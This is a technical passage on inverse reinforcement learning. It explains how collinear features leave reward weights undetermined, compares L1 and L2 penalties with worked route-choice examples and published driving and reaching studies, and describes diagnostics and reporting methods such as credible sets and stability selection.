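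An L2 penalty tends to cause the opposite error, making people with different values look almost the same. With the same features, someone who values only the first gets weights of about 0.72 and 0.60, and someone who values only the second gets 0.60 and 0.72. But given a choice between one unit of each feature, the first person would choose the first feature 80% of the time, and the second person would choose it 20% of the time.

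The amount of data can also create a spurious difference. If the person who values only the first feature provides 10,000 demonstrations instead of 100, and λ stays at 10, the weights become 1.32 and 0.06. A frequent user and an occasional one could therefore appear to have very different preferences when both want the same thing.

### Editing or deleting one weight

Suppose the designer of a delivery robot starts from the L2 weights, 0.54 for paving and 0.54 for lighting, and deletes lighting because the robot has headlights. The total falls from 1.08 to 0.54, and the probability of route A falls from 75% to 63%. If the designer instead refits the model without lighting, paving's weight rises to 0.90 and the probability is 71%. Under the L1 weights, 0.85 for paving and 0 for lighting, deleting lighting changes nothing, while deleting paving reduces the probability from 70% to 50%.

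Refitting without each feature in turn can also mislead a designer. Removing either paving or lighting from the L2 model and refitting lowers the log-likelihood of the 100 choices by only 1.3, so each feature looks dispensable, but removing both lowers it by 18.5.

An edit can also change behaviour elsewhere while leaving the recorded behaviour unchanged. Adding 1 to the paving weight and subtracting 1 from the lighting weight keeps the probability of route A at 75%. But the same edit raises the predicted probability of choosing a paved, dark route over a lit, unpaved one from 50% to 88%.

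Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, calibrated a model of interacting drivers to recorded trajectories. The data did not identify two of the model's weights, one on avoiding predicted conflicts and one on steering effort, but these weights strongly affected new simulations in which the modeled vehicles reacted to each other. In conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, 43% of simulations ended in a collision. They used the freedom in the two weights to meet safety and comfort targets, which, together with a stiffer barrier against contact, reduced the collision rate to zero.

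Khakpour and colleagues used Bayesian optimization rather than IRL, and the weights may have been undetermined for reasons other than collinearity. Their result still shows that a weight that barely affects the fit can strongly affect safety.

### Offering the features separately

The split affects predictions when the choice is between a paved, dark route with features (1, 0) and a lit, unpaved route with features (0, 1). The L2 model gives each route a probability of 50%. The L1 model gives 70% to whichever route has the feature with nonzero weight.

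We can compare these predictions by their log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. The table shows how much the average log loss per choice exceeds that of a model that uses the true probabilities.

| Agent values | Actual probability of paved route | L2 | L1, kept paving | L1, kept lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only paving | 80% | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
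| Both equally | 50% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Only lighting | 20% | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

L2 is a hedge when the agent values only one of the two features. If L1 is equally likely to keep either feature, its average excess loss is 0.28, compared with 0.19 for L2. L1 does better only if it keeps the right feature more than about two-thirds of the time. Knowing that only one feature matters is therefore not enough to justify L1 for identical features, because a designer can't tell from the demonstrations which one it is.

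### The cost of choosing on someone's behalf

The comparison changes somewhat if the designer uses the weights to choose a route for the agent. Regret is then the true reward of the best available route minus that of the chosen one. Suppose the agent values only one of two identical features, with a weight of 1.386, and the available routes have feature values (1, 0) and (0, 1). With L1 weights, the designer picks the wrong route half the time, for an average regret of 0.69. L2 weights give both routes the same reward, so the designer has to pick at random and the average regret is the same.

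L2 has an advantage when a compromise is available. Suppose a third route is paved and lit for 60% of its length, with features (0.6, 0.6). The L2 weights favour this route, which has a regret of 0.55 whichever feature the agent values. L1 still favours the route with the feature it kept. L2 has this advantage because, if the designer has no reason to favour either feature, equal weights are the average of what the designer believes. Ramachandran and Amir gave the same reason for using the posterior mean.

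The best argument for L1 applies to nearly identical features, where the data still contain some information about which one matters. The next table uses the same three routes, with weights fitted to 100 demonstrations of two standardized features, and leaves out the small error in the total weight.

| Correlation | Agent values | Average regret, L2 | Average regret, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One feature | 0.55 | 0.69 |
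| 1 | Both equally | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | One feature | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.999 | Both equally | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | One feature | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | Both equally | 0.01 | 0.12 |

When the correlation is 0.99 and the agent values only one feature, L1 has less than half the regret of L2, because L2 removes most of the estimated difference and usually selects the compromise. For this set of routes, L1 is the better choice if the designer thinks there is more than about a 31% chance that only one feature matters.

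That advantage depends on the strength of the L2 penalty. Reducing the L2 fit's λ from 10 to 1 lowers its regret to 0.22 if the agent values one feature and raises it to 0.10 if the agent values both. In both cases, its regret is then no higher than L1's. Without the compromise route, the two penalties would always select the same route here, because neither reverses the order of the unpenalized weights.

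No published IRL experiment appears to compare L1 and L2 penalties on the same collinear features. Mehrdad and colleagues come closest with MO-IRL, but they compared results with and without a combined L1 and L2 penalty, so their test cannot separate the effects of the two.

A similar comparison exists for robots that learn from physical corrections. When a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the push may also change the arm's height and its distance from the person. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes an "all-at-once" rule that updates the weight of every feature the correction changed, and a "one-at-a-time" rule that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. The second rule assumes the person meant to change only one feature. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), Bajcsy and colleagues showed that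 updating only the most changed feature reduced unintended learning.

This supports selecting one feature when people correct one thing at a time, but it does not show that selection finds the right feature when two always change together. If a correction moves a robot from route B to route A, paving and lighting change equally, and the rule has no basis for choosing between them. If route A has two lamps, lighting changes more, so the rule always chooses it.

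### Uses that do not depend on the split

The split is harmless if paving and lighting also coincide wherever the designer applies the model. The weights (0.54, 0.54) and (1.08, 0) then give the same predictions for every route, including routes to new destinations. If each minute of travel has a weight of −0.2, a total of 1.08 means a paved, lit route is worth a detour of about five minutes, however the fit divides the credit. The total still depends on the penalty and the number of copies.

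*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an urban driving planner that comes close to this harmless case. The planner generates 10 to 30 candidate trajectories in each scene and scores them with a linear cost. The cost's features are deviation from the speed limit, maximum acceleration, maximum jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), maximum lateral acceleration, headway, lateral distance and predicted collisions. Its weights come from maximum-entropy IRL with an L2 penalty of 0.01.

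Two of these features are exactly collinear whenever the car starts at a steady speed. Each candidate reaches its target speed after five seconds along a polynomial curve whose acceleration is zero at the end. If acceleration is also zero at the start, a speed change of Δv has

maximum acceleration = 1.5 Δv/5 = 0.30 Δv

maximum jerk = 6 Δv/5² = 0.24 Δv

Maximum jerk is therefore always 0.8 times maximum acceleration, so the scores of such candidates depend only on a combination of the two weights. With a different generator that could reach the same acceleration gently or abruptly, the split between the weights would affect the scores.

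Huang, Liu and colleagues measured how closely the planner matched human driving in 2,246 test scenes from the same dataset. One of the planner's three highest-rated trajectories was the closest candidate to the human one in 69.9% of scenes, compared with 68.6% for a neural network trained to select trajectories. The arbitrary split of weight between acceleration and jerk probably did little harm, because they used the weights to rank candidates from the same generator that supplied the training comparisons.

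### Human reaching

Researchers who study movement often want the weights themselves, in the hope of learning what the nervous system optimizes. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) tested this use on simulated walking with known costs. Under ideal conditions, the method recovered weights close to the true ones. With irrelevant "distractor" costs added, it tried weights close to the true ones but found a slightly lower trajectory error with substantial weight on the distractors. The paper gives squared and cubed joint torque as an example of redundant costs, and suggests an L1 penalty to find a shorter list. The penalty could shorten the list, but which of two such costs it favored would depend partly on their numerical size.

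Two recent studies applied versions of MO-IRL to recordings of people pointing at a vertical bar while moving only the shoulder and elbow. Both used seven candidate costs:

- hand velocity
- joint velocity
- a "geodesic" cost proportional to kinetic energy
- mechanical energy
- joint acceleration
- joint torque
- the rate of change of joint torque

The hand-velocity, joint-velocity and geodesic costs are all sums of squares and products of joint velocities, with coefficients that depend on the arm's posture. If the posture changes little during part of a reach, the three costs can become nearly collinear.

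In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad and colleagues fitted weights to ten trials from one person for each of five starting postures, then tested them on a second person. They divided each movement into one, six or eight sections with separate weights, and charted the normalized weights. With constant weights, the average joint-angle error was 10.4 degrees in training and 11.5 degrees for the second person. With eight sections, it was 5.6 and 8.2 degrees. They concluded that joint acceleration plays a dominant role at the start and end of a reach, while energy appeared only marginally, in three of the five postures.

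*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extended the analysis to 15 people and again found joint acceleration dominant, with a smaller contribution from torque change in the middle of the movement. Its charts show the same pattern whether the weights were fitted to each person and posture, to each person, or to everyone together. The paper reports that a single cost function for everyone had 28% less error than an earlier model, but the averages it lists for the five postures imply about 20%.

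The predictions support weights that vary over time more strongly than they support any particular cost. Neither study reports correlations between the seven costs, and the 2025 study leaves tests of sensitivity to individual costs for future work.

The update rule may itself favour acceleration. Its L2 penalty normally makes the weights of exactly proportional costs change in proportion to the costs' sizes. For a standard smooth reach by one joint lasting T seconds, with angles in radians,

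squared acceleration, summed over time = (12/T²) × squared velocity, summed over time

In a half-second reach, the acceleration cost is 48 times the velocity cost. Among reaches that differ only in distance, the two costs are exactly proportional, so the rule would change the acceleration weight 48 times as much, and that change would contribute 48² = 2,304 times as much to the total cost. An acceleration weight could therefore dominate even if the nervous system has no corresponding preference. This doesn't show that acceleration is unimportant, because real reaches also differ in shape, which partly separates the two costs.

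Agreement across people and postures does not remove this concern, because every fit used the same costs and update rule. The number of weights adds to the concern, because the 2026 study used a separate set of seven weights for each pair of consecutive samples, or 3.5 weights per sample, while each sample contains only two joint angles. Repeated trials from one posture are similar, so they may do little to determine the extra weights.

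Both studies disagree with Berret and colleagues, who gave energy a dominant role in the same kind of movement. The 2025 study suggests that different ways of normalizing the costs may explain the disagreement, as expected if scale affects the split. The 2026 study adds that the earlier model had large errors, so many combinations of costs could have fitted equally badly and the energy explanation may not be identifiable. The running example shows that this problem can remain even when errors are small.

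The 2026 study also argues that using joint velocities as well as positions makes the weights easier to identify. Adding velocities can change which errors matter most in the fit. But velocities come from the same recorded motion, so they can't distinguish costs that coincide over all the movements being compared.

### Individual drivers

Researchers who fit maximum-entropy models of driving often treat the weights as a description of a person's style. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv) fits a separate linear reward to each of 100 highway drivers. The features are speed, longitudinal and lateral acceleration, longitudinal jerk, risk to the front and rear, collisions, and the braking the driver would force on others. As described earlier, the paper uses a weak L2 penalty, random starting weights and a fixed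 collision weight.

In their example cases, Huang, Wu and Lv highlighted each driver's three largest weights apart from the collision weight. They concluded that most drivers care about risk to the front and rear but differ in their other priorities. For example, they described one driver as valuing speed more than comfort, and another as mainly concerned with comfort.

Their candidates use the same kind of speed curve as the urban planner. If a candidate starts at a steady speed and changes it by Δv over five seconds, its absolute acceleration totals Δv and its absolute jerk totals 0.6Δv, apart from small errors in following the curve. Acceleration and jerk are therefore nearly collinear in scenes that start at a steady speed. Suppose a driver's dislike of changing speed has a total weight of 1.2 after scaling, and three other features have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If acceleration gets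 all of the 1.2, it ranks first. If acceleration and jerk get 0.6 each, neither ranks in the top three.

Other features also move together. When a driver stays in lane, the candidates differ only in their target speed. A higher speed shortens the gap ahead and lengthens the gap behind, so speed, front risk and rear risk all change at once. Their different curves help to separate them. Lane changes also help, but half of the 100 drivers never changed lanes.

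Huang, Wu and Lv do not report correlations between features or repeat the fits from different starting weights. Their fitted weights predict well on 15 test segments per driver, with a typical position error of 2.07 metres after five seconds, but this is weak evidence that the weights are stable. They took 50 five-second segments from each driver's recording of 50 to 70 seconds, so neighbouring segments must overlap. They then assigned segments randomly to training and testing, so most test segments probably share several seconds with training segments.

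They also refitted the model without the feature for forcing others to brake. The test error rose from 2.07 to 2.20 metres for individual rewards and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres for a reward shared by all drivers, so the feature carries information that the other features do not fully replace. But the size of the increase does not measure how much drivers care about inconveniencing others, because the remaining weights can take over part of the feature's role when the model is refitted.

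In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021) treated variation in the weights as a property of the driver. They recorded 270 simulator runs of one driver following another vehicle, divided the training runs into three-second segments, and fitted separate weights to each segment. They used the distribution of these weights to represent the "richness" of the driver's behaviour.

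Two of their features are identical when the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed during each one-second planning window. One measures deviation from that vehicle's current speed, and the other measures deviation from a desired speed, which they set to the vehicle's highest speed within the window. Even if the vehicle accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the two reference speeds differ by at most 1 metre per second.

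There was no penalty, and every weight started at 1, so identical features would keep equal weights. The starting values also limit the result in another way. Each update moves the weight vector by a fixed length, initially 0.2, which halves every five epochs. If each epoch is one update, the total distance cannot exceed

5 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + …) = 2

The weights would therefore settle near their starting values even if a large feature mismatch remained. Ozkan and colleagues report that the weights converged after about 30 iterations, by which time the step length would have fallen to about 0.006.

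Ozkan and colleagues noticed that the learned weights depend on each other. They modeled this dependence with a copula, a function that describes how variables move together, and drew complete sets of weights from the fitted distribution. This is sensible for prediction. With two fully fitted features of correlation 0.99 and 100 demonstrations, the sum of the two weights has a standard error of 0.10, but drawing the weights independently would raise its standard deviation to 1.00.

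Their model predicted speed with an error of 1.43 metres per second, compared with 1.88 for a model with a single set of weights. The improvement suggests that a distribution of costs captures variation in driving. But short segments, collinear features and a limited number of steps can also make the fitted weights vary, so the result does not show that the driver's preferences changed every three seconds.

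## Checks and better ways to report weights

Before interpreting individual weights, a designer can check how far the demonstrations determine them. The steps below are to list the undetermined directions, refit the model under several changes, and compare the prior with the posterior.

### Step 1: list the undetermined directions

Start with the covariance of the features under the fitted model, computed over the trajectories that the program compares. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are directions in which the weights can move without much effect on the fit. Along a direction v of length 1, an approximate 95% interval extends

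1.96 / √(n Var_w(v·f))

on either side of the unpenalized estimate. For two standardized features with correlation 0.99 and 100 demonstrations, this distance is 0.14 along the total weight and 1.96 along the split. For paving and lighting in the running example, it is infinite along the split.

The list also shows which summaries of the weights are safe to report. The demonstrations determine a combination c·w only if c·v = 0 for every undetermined direction v. For paving and lighting, v is (1, −1), so the demonstrations determine the sum of the weights, where c = (1, 1), but not the paving weight alone, where c = (1, 0). For the five lane indicators, v is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so they determine the difference between any two lane weights but no single lane weight.

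With three identical features, there are two independent undetermined directions, and a program may return any perpendicular pair of eigenvectors that spans them, so it is better to test the combinations of interest than to interpret each eigenvector separately. Exact ties appear whatever units the features are in, but the ranking of near-ties depends on the features' scales. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation under the model makes the features comparable, but it can hide how little a feature varies, as with the pelvis distances in the reaching study by Mainprice and colleagues.

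The covariance of the demonstrations is a poor substitute. In the example where route C is unused, the difference between paving and lighting has zero variance in the demonstrations but a variance of 0.13 under the L2 fit.

Even the right covariance does not reveal samples that contain too few kinds of trajectory or a collinear feature that the designer never listed, both described earlier.

### Step 2: refit under changes

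The next table shows paving and lighting weights for the 100 route choices, with λ = 10 for both penalties. The last row gives contributions to route A's reward instead of weights, so the change of units does not affect the comparison.

| Change | L2 penalty | L1 penalty, coordinate descent | No penalty, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.85, 0 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Resample the demonstrations | Each ± 0.08, always equal | 0.85 ± 0.19, always 0 | Each ± 0.13, always equal |
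| List lighting first | No change | 0, 0.85 | No change |
| Start from (0, 0.5) | No change | 0.35, 0.50 | 0.44, 0.94 |
| Reduce λ to 1 | 0.67, 0.67 | 1.32, 0 | Not applicable |
| Count two lamps on route A | 0.25, 0.99 | 0, 1.10 | 0.28, 1.11 |

Resampling alone is misleading here. The L2 penalty makes the two weights equal in every resample, so their difference appears to be exactly zero with no uncertainty. Resampling measures the effect of chance in the demonstrations, which cannot change the split in this case. The L2 fit also passes the tests of feature order and starting values, because its solution is unique. Of these checks, only the change of units shows that the demonstrations don't determine the split.

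Resampling works better for nearly identical features. Without a penalty, the two weights each vary much more between resamples than their sum does, so a plot of one against the other would show a narrow diagonal band. An L2 penalty shortens the band, so the designer should repeat the resampling with a much weaker penalty. The resamples should consist of whole recordings, because overlapping segments of the same drive make the refits too similar.

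Another option is to refit the model on random subsets of the features. *Structural randomised selection* (Wang, Richardson and Hill, 2022) does this for regression, drawing a random number of features from each correlated group and averaging the results. The aim was to improve on the elastic net, which estimates poorly when correlated features have effects of different sizes or opposite signs. For paving and lighting, such refits would show that either feature alone is enough to explain the choices. The averaged weights are hard to interpret, though, because the paving weight includes the credit for lighting whenever lighting is left out.

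### Step 3: compare the prior and posterior of the difference

In Bayesian IRL, the designer can compare the distribution of w₁ − w₂ before and after the demonstrations. The table shows this comparison for the running example with independent Gaussian priors.

| Quantity | Prior, variance 0.1 | Posterior | Prior, variance 1 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ − w₂ | 0 ± 0.45 | 0 ± 0.45 | 0 ± 1.41 | 0 ± 1.41 |
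| w₁ + w₂ | 0 ± 0.45 | 1.09 ± 0.21 | 0 ± 1.41 | 1.36 ± 0.25 |
| w₁ | 0 ± 0.32 | 0.54 ± 0.25 | 0 ± 1.00 | 0.68 ± 0.72 |

The difference between the two weights has the same distribution before and after the 100 choices, so the choices contain no information about the split. Checking only the paving weight would be misleading. Its average rises and its spread falls, but only because the demonstrations determine the total and the prior assigns half of it to paving.

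A designer who has only a MAP estimate with an L2 penalty can approximate the share of the prior variance that remains along a direction v of length 1:

λ / (λ + n Var_w(v·f))

This extends the earlier formula for two correlated features to any direction, and it gives 100% for paving and lighting.

The right quantity to compare is the one along the undetermined direction from step 1, which is not always the plain difference w₁ − w₂. If route A has two lamps, that direction is (2, −1), and the quantity whose posterior matches its prior is 2w₁ − w₂. The average of w₁ − w₂ moves from 0 to about −0.25, which a designer could mistake for evidence that the agent prefers lamps.

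The comparison needs more care with other priors. Under a Laplace prior, the demonstrations widen the distribution of the difference between the two weights without favouring either feature. The comparison therefore has to hold the total of the weights fixed, for example by reweighting prior draws so that their totals follow the posterior distribution.

The split can be wrong even when the posterior differs from the prior. If paved routes also tend to be flatter and slope is not among the model's features, the demonstrations can narrow the posterior around a split in which the weight on paving includes a preference for flat routes.

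### Can the features explain the behaviour at all?

The three steps take the feature list as given. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, propose a way to test the list itself for inverse optimal control. They consider every set of nonnegative weights that add up to one, find the optimal motion for each, and measure the distance from the observed motion to the nearest optimal one. If that distance is large, no such weighting of the listed costs explains the motion.

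The exact distance is usually too hard to compute, but a local search over weights gives an upper bound. When the costs are quadratic, a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization over matrices, gives a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the error the designer would accept, the list needs different costs.

In a toy example with five quadratic costs and 100 noisy two-dimensional points, the average lower bound was 3.78, and the local search found 4.09, which was also the true value. A faster, widely used method chooses the weights that come closest to satisfying the conditions for an optimum, and its result was 6.98 away on average. Poor weights can therefore come from a poor list combined with a method that assumes the list is right.

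A distance of zero would not validate the weights, because many weightings can share the same optimum, as Bečanović and colleagues note. Adding a copy of an existing cost leaves the distance unchanged but increases the number of weightings that achieve it.

### Totals, differences and ranges

The designer should report the combinations of weights that the demonstrations determine. In the running example, the designer could report that being paved and lit adds 1.39 to a route's reward, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 1.9, and that the demonstrations do not determine how much each feature contributes. These figures use no penalty. With a prior variance of 0.1, the total is 1.09 and the interval is about 0.7 to 1.5, so the report should also give the prior.

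When features have different units, the total has to add their contributions rather than their weights. If route A has two lamps, the total for a change from route B to route A is w₁ + 2w₂, and the report should state which change it describes. For differences between weights, the report should show the prior and posterior intervals side by side. If the designer is willing to assume that neither weight is negative, it is also informative to report each weight's possible range in the unpenalized fit, which is 0 to 1.39.

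These summaries leave out some detail. The designer has to choose how strongly two features must be correlated to be grouped together, and a low threshold merges features that more demonstrations could have separated.

### Sets of interchangeable features

Geneticists have a similar reporting problem, because neighbouring genetic variants often have correlations above 0.99. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the "sum of single effects" model to express uncertainty about which variables to select. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (Yang, Tayeb and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to data on when an event such as a diagnosis occurs.

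The model writes the weight vector as a sum of L simple vectors:

w = b₁γ₁ + b₂γ₂ + … + b_Lγ_L

Each γ contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so each effect belongs to exactly one feature, and each b has a Gaussian prior. If there is only one effect, the posterior probability that it belongs to feature j is

αⱼ = πⱼBFⱼ / Σₘ πₘBFₘ

Here πⱼ is the prior probability, and BFⱼ is the Bayes factor, the average likelihood when only feature j has a weight, divided by the likelihood when no feature has one. To form a 95% credible set, we add features in decreasing order of α until their probabilities sum to at least 95%.

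Suppose the designer in the running example also lists a feature for shade, which is equal on both routes. With a prior variance of 1 for b, the Bayes factors are about 20 million for paving, 20 million for lighting and 1 for shade. The inclusion probabilities are 50%, 50% and nearly zero, so the credible set is {paving, lighting}. Reporting this set avoids the misleadingly low inclusion probabilities of single features, a problem that *Prescreen, Then Subsample* (2026) also describes.

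When there are several effects, the program updates one at a time while holding the others fixed. It can then discard sets with low "purity", in which at least one pair of members is only weakly correlated. Yang and colleagues used their version on asthma data and found 14 risk variants in eight regions of the genome, six of them with an inclusion probability above 50%. They note that the approach adapts easily to logistic regression, which is effectively the model in the running example. A larger IRL problem would take a lot of computation, because every update requires a separate one-feature fit for each candidate, usually with planning.

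The wording "one of these features" comes from the model's assumption, not from the demonstrations. An agent who values paving and lighting equally would produce the same credible set as one who values only paving.

Experience in genetics suggests two further difficulties. *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases* sometimes got overlapping sets, so it tried values of L from 2 to 10 and kept the largest for which no two sets contained correlated variants. In simulations, *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping* (Hutchinson, Watson and Wallace, 2020) found that credible sets usually contain the causal variant more often than their stated probability implies, so the sets can be larger than necessary.

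### Group penalties and representatives

A group penalty selects or drops related features together. The usual version charges a group of m features

λ√m × √(sum of the group's squared weights)

For paving and lighting with λ = 10, a group penalty gives each feature a weight of 0.42, for a total of 0.85, the same as under an L1 penalty. Within the group it divides credit as an L2 penalty does, so with two lamps, lighting would supply 80% of the reward. Which groups are selected can be informative, but the weights inside them still depend on units. The designer also has to define the groups.

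Hussami and Tibshirani (2013), in *A Component Lasso*, form the groups from the data, clustering features by covariance. They fit each cluster separately, then multiply each cluster's prediction by its own nonnegative number. In a simulation with eight features in two uncorrelated clusters and 20 training observations, the median error was 4.76, compared with 7.16 for the lasso and 5.8 for the elastic net. Separate fits are biased when the clusters are correlated. If a designer put paving and lighting in different clusters, each unpenalized fit would give a weight of 1.386, and together they would predict route A 94% of the time before the final step rescaled them.

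A simpler approach is to keep one feature from each cluster or replace the cluster with its average. Under an L2 penalty this removes the advantage of duplicates, so good roads and quiet cafés from the earlier example would each get 0.90. However, the model can no longer represent small differences between the features, even where they matter. The resulting feature also needs a name that covers the whole cluster, such as "paved and lit" rather than "paving".

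### Stability selection

Stability selection repeats an L1 fit, such as the lasso, on many random halves of the data and keeps the features selected in more than a chosen fraction of the fits. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, show that this can fail when features are correlated. If q features are equally good proxies for the same hidden quantity, the lasso tends to pick one of them each time, so each feature's selection rate approaches 1/q.

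Faletto and Bien simulated 200 observations of 100 features. Ten were stand-ins for an important hidden variable, each with correlation 0.9 to it, ten had weak effects of their own, and 80 were noise. The lasso selected the stand-ins less often than many of the weak features, although any one stand-in would have predicted better. Faletto and Bien instead count how often the lasso selects at least one member of a cluster of correlated features. They then average the cluster's members, with weights that can depend on how often the lasso selected each one.

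In the earlier calculations for L1 fits, with a correlation of 0.999 and 100 demonstrations, the fit keeps each of two equally valued reward features in about 62% of datasets and at least one of them in practically all. A 70% threshold would drop both features if applied to each separately, but would retain the cluster if applied to the pair.

The method fails differently when two features are identical. If coordinate descent always processes paving before an identical lighting feature, it selects paving in 100% of the subsamples and lighting in none, so the selection looks perfectly stable. Shuffling the feature order before each fit would bring both rates close to 50%. The method's main drawback in IRL is computing time, since 100 subsamples require 100 complete fits.

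### Automatic feature selection in IRL

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select features before fitting any weights. The candidates are the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products. They estimate each demonstrated trajectory's probability from the density of the states it visits, then rank each candidate separately by how well it predicts the logarithm of that probability. Finally, they use maximum-entropy IRL to fit weights for the top-ranked candidates.

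They compared the resulting policies on three control tasks with 100 or 200 expert trajectories each. The scores are average rewards under the true reward function, so higher is better.

| Features used | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500.0 |
| Random selection | −846.9 | 8.4 | −499.8 |
| Hand-picked | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500.0 |
| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
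| Automatic selection | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −157.0 | 500.0 | −73.5 |

Selection clearly beat using all candidates on CartPole and made little difference to the score on the other two tasks.

Ranking features separately does not handle collinearity. Identical features get identical scores, so they are normally selected or rejected together, and a cluster of near-copies can displace a useful feature. Some candidate features are also exactly related, because the pendulum's state includes the sine and cosine of its angle, whose squares always sum to one. The published algorithm draws each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and has no penalty. The difference between the weights of two identical features would therefore keep its random starting value, which has a standard deviation of 0.82.

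A follow-up paper, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), added products of three state variables and moved to simulated walking and running robots. The rewards had 10 to 20 weights, while the neural networks in two competing methods had 609 parameters. On the Walker2d robot, the learned policy scored 3,108, compared with 1,856 for the better competitor and 4,242 for the expert.

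Baimukashev and colleagues also interpret and edit the weights. For a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, they doubled and halved the coefficient on forward velocity. Doubling it raised the average speed from 0.12 to 0.17 and halving it lowered the average to 0.09, as intended, though speeds within each condition varied by about as much as their averages. The edit shows how the coefficient affects the new policy, but not that the fit gave velocity the right share of credit. Six terms of that reward contain forward velocity as a factor, so some of them may be strongly correlated. With so few weights, it would be practical to repeat the selection on resampled trajectories and check whether the same terms are selected again.

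### Demonstrations that separate the features

New choices can resolve an ambiguity that no penalty can. For a choice between two trajectories whose features differ by Δf, the curvature that the choice adds to the log-likelihood along an undetermined direction v is

p(1 − p)(v·Δf)²

where p is the probability of choosing the first trajectory. The best question therefore offers two options that are about equally attractive but differ as much as possible along v.

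For paving and lighting, that means a choice between a paved, dark route and a lit, unpaved one. If the agent takes the paved route in 16 of 20 such choices, the paving weight exceeds the lighting weight by 1.39 ± 0.56. Combined with the original 100 choices, this gives weights of 1.39 ± 0.31 for paving and 0 ± 0.31 for lighting. The 20 choices also favour an agent that values only paving over one that values both equally, by odds of about 47 to 1. A choice between the paved, dark route and a route with neither feature adds at most a quarter as much curvature along the split.

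The designer could create such choices by switching off the lamps on some nights, provided the agent knows they are off before setting out. Asking people about hypothetical routes is easier, but their answers may differ from what they do. Changing the environment can also change the preference, for example if paving matters more to people who cannot see the ground.

### One reward for varied demonstrators

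Different demonstrators sometimes separate features without a planned experiment. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, assume that all demonstrators share a goal but have individual preferences, which can create misleading correlations when a program pools their data. Their method looks for a reward that is close to the best fit for each group separately. In maximum-entropy IRL this leads to a penalty equal to the squared length of each group's feature mismatch:

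λ_I Σₑ ‖f̄ₑ − E_w[f]‖²

where f̄ₑ holds the average features of group e. If the features are fixed and all groups share an environment, the penalty is smallest when the model matches the unweighted mean of the group averages, so a group with one trajectory counts as much as a group with 40. It cannot divide credit between paving and lighting if the two coincide for every group, because every mismatch then depends only on the total weight. It could help if some demonstrators had used paved, dark routes.

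Ovinnikov and colleagues first tested the method on a grid where three groups travelled between the same two corners by different paths. The group sizes are 40, 10 and 1 in the text but 400, 25 and 3 in a figure caption. They compared fits with no penalty, an L2 penalty of 0.001, and their own penalty at 0.01 and 0.05. From maps of the learned rewards, they concluded that the unpenalized and L2 fits overfitted the demonstrated paths and that their own penalty captured what the groups had in common. This is weak evidence against L2 penalties in general, because they tried only one small L2 strength and reported no numerical score for this test.

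In their larger tests, they used simulated robots and ten demonstrations per task. They learned a reward, changed the robot's physical properties and trained a new policy on that reward. With one of three base algorithms and altered body masses, the invariance penalty scored 4,163 on Walker2d, compared with 3,388 for a penalty that keeps the reward smooth. On Hopper, the invariance penalty scored slightly lower, at 3,335 compared with 3,383. These tests had no L2 baseline, and the best penalty strength varied between tasks. Neural networks learned the features in both sets of experiments, so the results are about transfer to new conditions, not the weights of named features.

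A more recent approach relies on assumptions about the reward's structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) starts with all the time-varying rewards that explain a policy. It then selects the reward that changes least often, or one that needs the fewest features, inferring those features as well as their weights.

The number of features may be meaningful in that second case, but the individual weights are not meaningful. If U is the matrix of inferred features and α is the vector of weights, the reward is Uα, and for any invertible matrix M, the features UM with weights M⁻¹α give the same reward.
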